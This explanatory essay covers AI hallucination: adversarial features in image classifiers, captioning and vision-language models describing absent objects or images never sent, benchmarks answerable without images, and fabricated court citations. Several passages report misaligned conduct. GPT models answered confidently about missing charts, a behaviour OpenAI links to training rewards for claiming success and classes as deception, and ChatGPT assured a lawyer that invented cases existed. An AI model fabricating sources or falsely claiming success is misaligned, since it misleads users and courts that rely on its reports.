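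The standard classifier labeled 31.8% of those 2,140 photographs correctly once their finest detail was removed, so that detail had apparently been misleading it. When the researchers transferred the detail to other photographs, the wrong label went with it in only 0.17% of pairs, so the detail misleads the classifier only in combination with the rest of its own picture. Any two classifiers will disagree on some images by chance, so non-robust features need not explain all 2,140 errors. Still, the result connects errors that people cause deliberately with errors that occur on their own.

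### What this means for the skiers

Google has not published the training data or weights of its image-labelling service. Ilyas and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper on the attack that the service did not even have a public list of labels. Any account of why the skier image worked is therefore an inference from experiments on other classifiers.

Most likely, the service had learned non-robust features for "dog" from labelled photographs, and LabSix's program strengthened them while raising the score. The size of the change fits this explanation. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the limit as 0.1, or about 25 steps per colour value, whereas bugs had almost disappeared by eight steps in the CIFAR-10 tests. But those tests used much smaller images and a different network, and the attackers could read its weights.

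LabSix's program started from a photograph of a real dog, so faint traces of the dog's shape may also have survived in the final image. Part of the "dog" score could then have come from an ordinary visible feature at very low contrast, much like the leakage Goh measured.

Testing the image on other, separately trained classifiers would help show whether the cause is a shared feature or a bug. If several of them also labeled it "dog", a quirk of Google's network would be an unlikely cause. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because nearly half of the ordinary attacks in Nakkiran's test also failed to fool a new classifier.

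## Vision models that describe objects and pictures that are not there

Vision models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. A captioning model may write that a woman is sitting on a bench when the photograph contains no bench, an error that researchers call object hallucination. In 2018 researchers usually graded captions by their similarity to captions that people had written for the same picture, and a caption could score well while naming something absent. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) instead counted the absent objects that captions named.

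### Counting absent objects

They named their measure CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and defined a version for objects (instances) and a version for sentences:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

They applied it to MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined objects of 80 kinds and written captions. A program looks for words in the model's caption that name one of the 80 kinds. It uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it doesn't count a hot dog as a dog. An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. The program uses both because people leave things out of captions, while the outlines cover dining tables but not the coffee tables and side tables that people also call "table".

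A model called Neural Baby Talk captioned one picture "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, but the picture has no bench, so CHAIRi is 1/3 and CHAIRs is 1. Another model, TopDown, wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores 0 on both. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, with 0.87 against 0.54 for the correct one.

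The models differed mainly in how the picture reached the part of the network that wrote the words. This table gives the percentage of captions with an absent object, first for models trained to imitate human captions and then for models trained further to raise their CIDEr score:

| Model | Information from the picture | Imitation | Raising CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | One summary, repeated at every word | 17.7% | 17.7% |
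| FC | One summary, at the start only | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | Separate regions | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | Separate regions | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | Regions likely to hold an object | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | Labels from an object detector | 7.4% | not tested |

Models with information about separate regions made fewer of these errors. Extra training to raise CIDEr scores made three of the five models hallucinate more. TopDown's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while it hallucinated in many more captions, probably because CIDEr penalizes absent objects too little. Extra training to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones lowered one model's hallucination rate from 10.7% to 8.2%, although its CIDEr score also fell.

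### Why a kitchen gets a sink

The absent objects were usually related to the words before them or to what was really in the picture. In nearly every model, the most common one was a dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top", as when a caption described a pile of luggage sitting on top of one. "Kitchen" often came before an absent sink, and "laying" before an absent bed. Models also added laptops to pictures of cats and chairs to pictures of dogs. On average, the hallucinated object was the sixth word of nine, so the model had already written most of the caption.

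Training can produce these errors even if every training caption is accurate. Photographs of kitchens usually include a sink, so a model that learns to predict captions learns to expect one. Suppose nine in ten kitchen pictures contain a sink, and the model receives a kitchen picture with a half-hidden counter, which is four times as common when there is no sink. The odds of a sink start at 9 to 1, and dividing them by 4 to account for the view gives 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. The model will write "sink", and it will be right about most such pictures. But people who write captions rarely express doubt, so the model has little reason to learn to, and it will mention a sink without qualification even when there isn't one.

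A model may also rely too much on the language prior. To look for this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained an image model to predict objects from the picture alone and a language model to predict the next word from the words before it. They checked which of them would make the same error as the captioning model. One captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture of food with no fork in it. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's first choice for the last word was "fork", so the error probably came from the preceding words.

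They ran this check on TopDown and on four versions of it with parts removed. Removing parts raised the share of captions with an absent object from 10.8% to between 14.2% and 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors tended to resemble the language model's rather than the image model's. Within a single training run, errors first resembled the language model's and later the image model's. Captioning models seem to learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

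Pictures with unfamiliar combinations of objects test the effect of co-occurrence more directly. In one test, no pair of objects in the test captions had appeared together in the training captions. TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and FC's rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Neural Baby Talk's fell slightly, but the comparison wasn't fair because its object detector had already been trained on some of the test pictures.

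Hallucinating one object can also lead a model to hallucinate others. When TopDown was blocked from naming absent objects, the words after the original hallucination differed from the original caption 47.3% of the time. In some captions, a hallucinated dog led to a hallucinated frisbee.

### Whether the language prior overrides the picture

These captioning models are obsolete, but the vision-language models that replaced them showed the same pattern. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. The absent objects are chosen at random in the easiest version, while in the hardest they are things that usually appear alongside what is really there, such as a sink in a kitchen. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, tested four open models from 2023 and early 2024. LLaVA-1.5 answered 89.6% of the questions correctly in the easiest version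 but 80.1% in the hardest. The other three models also did worse in the hardest version, by 6 to 10 percentage points.

On CHAIR, between 41% and 51% of these models' descriptions contained an absent object, far more than in 2018. But only 12% to 14% of the objects they mentioned were absent, about the same as for the weakest captioning models of 2018. Longer descriptions probably explain most of the increase. If each object has a 13% chance of being absent and the errors are independent, a description that mentions five objects has about a 50% chance of containing at least one absent object.

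Xiao and colleagues claim that the models register the picture but the language prior overrides it, so the models are "silenced" rather than "blind". Part of their evidence concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts when the model chooses its next word. Attention often collects on parts of the picture that seem irrelevant, such as the background, and it did so even when the researchers supplied a plain block of colour. The model's internal ranking of possible next words stayed steady from layer to layer with the plain block, but swung back and forth in the middle layers with a real photograph. The researchers interpret this swinging as competition between the picture and the language prior.

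The swings show that the photograph influenced the middle of the network, but not that the network had identified the right objects before the prior took over, since a misread picture could cause swings too.

Xiao and colleagues also built a program to correct these errors. It pastes something incongruous into the background, such as a car on a football pitch, and compares the model's responses to the original and altered pictures. It then strengthens the visual features that stay stable and lowers the scores of words that appear to come from the language prior. For LLaVA-1.5, this cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 48.3% to 40.4%. However, the researchers are inconsistent about what the comparison should reveal. They write in one place that hallucinations fluctuate when the background changes and in another that words driven by the language prior barely react.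 The improvement fits their claim, but it would also fit the simpler claim that these models use the picture too little.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

For *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without attaching any images. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered confidently, as if they had the image, more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such an imaginary image a mirage.

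The answers were often specific. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked to name a celestial object, three models described Mars, Saturn and the Moon.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because an answer based on a mirage can be right. A model may describe a scan that doesn't exist and still choose the correct answer to a five-option exam question. But the description itself is a hallucination by the usual definition, because it presents a non-existent image as fact.

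The 60% figure depends on how the researchers counted mirages. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted any that neither expressed uncertainty nor mentioned the missing image, so an answer that gave general knowledge and described nothing would count. The rate also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

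Such wording implies that an image exists, as does a question about "this chest X-ray". In training, such questions almost always come with an X-ray. The language prior can therefore lead a model to respond as if a picture were present, as well as to fill in what it shows.

The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each and always without an image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered the two combined. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Each prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment, so the experiment measures which diagnoses the model gives once it treats the image as real, not how often it would make that mistake without the false statement.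 Uploads do fail in ordinary use, however, and a patient whose photograph of a mole did not arrive could receive a diagnosis of melanoma, with no sign in the answer that the photograph was missing.

### Scoring well without the images

The same study removed the images from six tests that are supposed to measure vision and gave the tests to four models. The tests covered radiology, microscopy, general medicine, university subjects and video. Each model's mirage score was its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. The averages for the models were 70–80%, and the averages for the tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top.

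For three of the models and three of the tests, the study gives enough detail to compare the accuracies themselves. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM general medicine and MMMU-Pro 30 university subjects. The last column gives the accuracy with images on the questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without them:

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
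|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

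Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case, but this is not true of Gemini-3-Pro by their own counts. Images added 36.7 points to its 32.1% accuracy on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to its 37.9% accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM. The model was the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them, so a better score on these tests can reflect better use of the images.

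Mirage scores also include lucky guesses. The radiology test, VQA-RAD, had only yes-or-no questions in this study. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, without using any clues in the text. MicroVQA questions have five options, so chance is 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's MicroVQA mirage score from 71% to 57%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 47% to 25%. Both are still well above zero, so the text must contain usable clues.

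Some clues are obvious. If a question describes a lifelong smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, "lung tumour" is a sensible answer even without the X-ray. Others come from how people or programs write tests. If the most detailed option is correct in 60% of the questions on a four-option test, a program that always picks it will score 60%, compared with 25% by chance, without any knowledge of medicine. The pretraining data may also have included the questions, since the tests are public. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about those tests. All the prompts in the main comparison named the test.

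To test how far such clues could take a model, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model, a version of Qwen2.5, came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in pretraining. On questions held back for testing, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The result shows that a model can rank first on this test without seeing an X-ray, but it is weak evidence about who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions by the same makers.

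The last column of the table comes from the researchers' proposed remedy of deleting every question that any of the models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each test. Lucky guesses account for much of this. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would answer correctly on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. The deletions also leave behind questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which makes the shortened tests harder for reasons unrelated to vision.

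On the shortened MicroVQA, the models did no better than chance even with the images. On the shortened MMMU-Pro, they answered 67–73% of the questions correctly, against a chance level of 25%. None of the three models had answered any of those questions without the pictures, so this result is hard to explain unless they used the pictures.

### Telling a model that the image is missing

To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, test makers often ask a model to guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, with reasons. It was less accurate on all three tests in the table above than when they left the image out without mentioning it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse when guessing in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Test makers who rely on guessing will therefore miss some of the questions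 that a model can answer from the text.

The researchers suggest that the model works in two modes, reasoning cautiously from the question when told to guess, and also drawing on hidden patterns in the test when it behaves as if an image exists. This would be an unusual case of false information improving accuracy, but it is plausible because the unmodified prompt looks more like the test questions in the training data. However, the experiment covered only one model, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the missing image.

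Developers would rather the model say that the image is missing. OpenAI tested for this by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It reported the results in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model in 2025. Its earlier model o3 still answered 87% of the time, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so 9% of the time. OpenAI also mentioned the result in its launch announcement and explained that reasoning models can learn during training to claim success or sound too sure because doing so earns rewards.

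To counter this, OpenAI had given GPT-5 tasks with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Removing the image from a question is one way to create such a task, so the CharXiv test closely resembled the training. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of vague, flawed or unanswerable questions. GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

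The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports CharXiv results separately for prompts with strict and lenient requirements on the form of the answer. GPT-5.1 answered questions about the missing charts about 34% of the time in both versions. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time with strict requirements and 54% with lenient ones. The split makes comparison with GPT-5's 9% uncertain, but the rate clearly rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

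OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room for an explanation, and says that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. That can explain the gap between 54% and 88.8%, but not the increase from 34% to 54% in the lenient version. GPT-5.1 also received the same strict prompts and did not answer more often. Strict formats also affect how to read the mirage scores, because the multiple-choice prompts in that study included the instruction that models "MUST select exactly one answer". Those scores show which questions a model can answer from text, but not whether it would have abstained if allowed to.

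OpenAI classifies these answers as deception. The test doesn't show that the model had any internal sign that the chart was missing, so calling them hallucinations requires fewer assumptions.

### Mirages when the image is present

If a model can answer without the image, it may also be ignoring the image when it has one. In June 2026, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They define mirage behaviour as giving an image-grounded answer even when the image is absent, and they extend the term to answers that a model gives with the image in front of it. Nobody can tell from such an answer whether the model used the picture, so they ask each question twice, with and without the image:

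- If the two answers agree and use similar words, the answer with the image is "mirage-like".
- If the model, when it has no image, expresses uncertainty or says that it needs one, the answer with the image is "non-mirage-like".
- If it gives a confident answer in both cases but the answers differ, the researchers leave the question out.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the numbers inside the network. To stop it from relying on the topic, they reworded each question four times and kept pairs in which the same image and nearly the same question had led to different labels. On yes-or-no and short-answer questions about radiology, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. On the other tests, the difference between the two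 classifiers was often small. On medical exam questions, for example, the probe was right 68% of the time for Ovis, and the classifier that used only words was right 67% of the time.

Another probe did much better, with 96–97% accuracy on the radiology questions. It used the difference between the network's internal states with and without the image. The high accuracy was to be expected, because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, and this probe had access to the internal state that went with that text. A model writing "I can't see an image" is in a very different state from one writing a diagnosis.

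Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from that. They proposed this partly because the probe worked best on the radiology questions, which give little away in their wording. To measure how much the wording gives away, they compared the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer *a* after the question *Q* with its probability after an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

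PHI = log *p*(*a* | *Q*) − log *p*(*a* | empty prompt)

A positive value means that the question alone makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average on MMMU-Pro was 1.20, so if the logarithm is natural, the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On the radiology questions the average was −0.41, so the text was slightly misleading. Mirage-like answers were still common there, and the researchers infer from this that the model must have used something other than clues in the text.

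The labels could also explain the result. When a question can only be answered yes or no, a model that examines the scan and a model that guesses will often give the same answer in similar words, and the researchers would label both answers mirage-like. They present the two processes as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. A direct test would change the internal numbers that the probe relies on and check whether the answer changes.

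### Telling sight from a lucky guess

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't show whether it used the picture. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual details models reported with an image and without one. They recommend routinely comparing a model's answers with and without the image. In related work, they built a system for heart scans that repeats a question in altered forms and without the image, and looks for answers that don't change. The models inside it still produced mirages, but the system as a whole produced none, and its diagnoses were just as accurate.

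However, agreement between the two conditions suggests, but does not prove, that a model is guessing. If an X-ray is normal and most X-rays are normal, a model that examines the scan and a model that guesses will both answer "normal".

A more revealing test is to ask the same question about two pictures with different correct answers, such as "Is there a sink?" about one kitchen with a sink and one without. A model that doesn't use the pictures answers "yes" with the same probability, *p*, each time, so its chance of getting both right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. A model that gets 80% of such pairs right must be using the pictures.

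A model that answers correctly about a picture with a sink and one without may still be using the wrong part of the pictures. If the picture without a sink shows a bedroom, a model that recognises kitchens and knows that they usually have sinks will get both answers right without detecting a sink. Both pictures therefore have to show kitchens, preferably the same one. An editing program could remove the sink, but it might leave faint traces in the pixels that a model could learn to use instead. Two ordinary photographs of the same kitchen, only one with the sink in view, would avoid this.

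## Invented court cases in legal filings

A language model asked for a source it can't look up may invent one, much as a vision model may describe a picture it never received. Court records document this kind of hallucination unusually well, because judges can put the people who relied on it under oath and question them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), federal judge P. Kevin Castel described how a New York law firm cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

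### How six invented decisions reached a court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused, or tolled, the deadline. His firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research service gave it little access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

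Schwartz began by asking ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy". It described the law in general terms and agreed that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, but it named no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. His requests implied that supporting cases existed, just as a question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, even when none was sent. The six invented cases, all supposedly claims against airlines, were *Varghese*, *Shaboon*, *Petersen*, *Martinez*, *Durden* and *Miller*.

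Peter LoDuca, a colleague admitted to practise in the federal court, signed the brief without reading any of the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca submitted them under oath. LoDuca also said he could not find another case, *Zicherman*, which the invented *Varghese* opinion cited as precedent.

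Schwartz admitted on 25 May that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots showing that he had asked it whether *Varghese* was real and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. It had generated plausible replies in a conversation in which *Varghese* had already been treated as real, without searching either database.

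Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to write to Mata and every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He faulted the lawyers most for continuing to defend the cases after the other side and the court had questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

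### What the judge found in the opinions

Castel thought the excerpts resembled real decisions on the surface, but he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion first describes a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then a different plaintiff, Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in one passage but is in Chapter 13 bankruptcy in another. The text stops without a conclusion.

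*Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to the real 1991 crash of a flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentions a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy, but Castel found no public record of one. *Petersen* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

Each sentence sounds like part of a judgment, but the sentences contradict one another. ChatGPT in early 2023 was much better at continuing a sentence in the right style than at keeping track of who was suing whom. Newer models keep long texts consistent far more reliably, so readers can no longer count on such contradictions to identify an invented opinion.

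### One citation taken apart

The first invented case was cited in full as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation gives the parties, the volume (925), the series of law reports (F.3d, the third series of the *Federal Reporter*), the first page (1339), the court (the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court) and the year.

Most of the Varghese citation follows patterns that a model can learn from other citations. The name of a passenger's lawsuit usually pairs a surname with an airline. Decisions of the federal appeals courts appear in the *Federal Reporter*, which numbers its volumes in order, so every real citation to volume 925 of the third series has a year close to 2019. But no pattern connects the name Varghese with page 1339. The page number depends on which decisions the publisher printed before the case, so a writer has to look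 it up or remember it. A model can learn it only from text that cites the case, and most cases appear in very little text.

Castel looked up what was really printed at the places that the invented citations gave. For eight of them, including some that *Varghese* itself cited, he recorded enough detail for a comparison:

| Invented citation | Real decision at that place |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
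| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, 174 F.3d 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *ISS Marine Services*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, 556 F.2d 709 (4th Cir. 1977) |
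| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, 772 F.3d 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th*, 330 B.R. 455 (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

The year is right for the volume in all eight citations, and the court matches in four. Six of the page numbers fall in the middle of another decision. The other two, for *Petersen* and *Holliday*, are the first pages of real decisions by the same courts. ChatGPT may have learned those strings of numbers and attached the wrong names to them, but luck could also explain the matches. If decisions average ten pages, one page in ten is a first page, and the chance that at least two of eight random page numbers are first pages is about 19%.

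*Zicherman* and *BDC 56* are also the names of real cases, the first at 516 U.S. 217 (1996) and the second at 330 F.3d 111 (2003). ChatGPT kept each name and volume number but changed the series of reports. It then gave a year that fits the new series, 2008 for *Zicherman* and 2005 for *BDC 56*. A model that predicts each part of a citation from the parts before it would change the year in this way, whereas a person miscopying the citation would probably have kept the original year.

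The supporting details of *Varghese* were just as well formed. Its docket number, 18-13694, starts with 18 for 2018, which fits a 2019 decision, but the number belongs to an immigrant's case against the attorney general. Of the three judges named, two sit on the Eleventh Circuit and one on the Fifth.

### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions from courts around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

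Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. In 885 of the American cases the person responsible was representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

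The number of new cases has since begun to fall. Charlotin's worldwide figures for 2026 are 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. The latest figures may still rise, because he probably adds many cases months after the ruling. His total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 decisions in that period.

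The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations go unnoticed. Errors that are harder to notice may also be replacing the obvious ones. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Checking that the cited case exists won't catch either kind of error.

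### A leading law firm and a murder case

Schwartz was new to ChatGPT and to this area of law, but specialists with training in AI tools have made the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, some of which the firm attributed to AI.

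The firm already required its lawyers to take a course before using AI tools. Its instructions included "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The lawyers on the motion had not followed the firm's policies. A second review also missed the errors, as Mukunda (2026) noted in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*. The opposing lawyers found some of the errors, as Avianca's lawyers had in 2023.

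In Georgia, false citations appeared in a judge's ruling. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to help write the state's arguments against the request and a draft order denying it. The trial judge adopted much of her draft in September 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) reports that Georgia's chief justice challenged her about the citations at a hearing in March 2026.

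At the hearing, Leslie said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later, she acknowledged in an affidavit that AI had generated them and she had not checked them. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court listed nine citations in the trial judge's order that were either invented or irrelevant. Leslie identified twelve more in her earlier briefs and withdrew nine from her brief on appeal. The court barred her from appearing before it for six months. It also cancelled the judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted, so Payne had to wait longer for a decision on her request.

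Prosecutors rarely appear in such cases. When Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, examined the American cases in Charlotin's database in 2025, it found none involving a prosecutor. The Georgia case also matters because other lawyers search and cite court orders, so a false citation in an order can pass into later research with a judge's authority behind it, whereas one in a brief misleads the people who read that brief. Legal databases have started to warn readers about such citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new Lexis notice stating that a decision "contains references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

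### What changes when a tool can search

ChatGPT answered Schwartz from its weights. A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation first searches a collection of real documents, such as court decisions, and adds the passages that best match the question to the prompt. The language model then writes an answer from those passages and can copy a citation from them instead of predicting its numbers one after another. This removes the main cause of invented cases like *Varghese*.

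Retrieval doesn't ensure a correct answer, however. Suppose a lawyer asks such a tool Schwartz's question. The real *Zicherman* decision might appear near the top of the results, since it involves an airline and the treaty that preceded the Montreal Convention. But it concerns the damages that relatives can claim after a death and does not discuss bankruptcy. The model could cite it correctly and still present it as support for pausing the deadline. A search that ranks documents by similarity also returns its closest matches even when no court has ruled on the question. The model should then answer that there is no such case, but it has to infer this from results that look relevant. It may also add claims from its weights that are in none of the documents.

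ChatGPT made this kind of error in 2023 even without retrieval. The *Varghese* opinion cites several real decisions, with correct names and numbers, for things that aren't in them. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, is about penalties for misconduct by lawyers. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation passes an automated check because the case exists and may even come from a related area of law. Software can confirm that a name, volume and page belong together, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

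The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to the UNC Law Library. If those rates held for every question and the errors were independent, a lawyer who asked five questions would have a 61% to 86% chance of getting at least one hallucination. The tools have changed since then, so the range is a poor guide to how they perform in late 2026, but the problem has not gone away. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research assistant from the makers of Westlaw, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill AI.

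Legal research products also appear in Charlotin's database. Vaquill AI counted 117 American cases involving lawyers in which the tool is named. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't show which kind of tool is safer, because they leave out lawyers who use each kind without trouble, and because in most cases the court never established which tool was responsible.

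Invented cases can also come from general web searches. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. People using a search engine can mistake such an answer, which a model wrote, for something the engine found.

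### Why readers miss the errors

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to read. For most of history this was a reasonable habit with detailed writing, because someone who wrote a polished paragraph with exact references had usually done the work of finding them. Language models can produce the same kind of paragraph without doing that work.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) calls the result a "fluency trap" and reports a test of it on 81 people. With only the text to go on, they rated fluent hallucinations 6.28 on average and true text 5.78. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.43), so the experiment shows that these readers could not reliably tell hallucinations from the truth, but not that people prefer hallucinations. The researchers propose showing readers how well a text's claims trace back to sources, so that they have something other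 than style to judge by.

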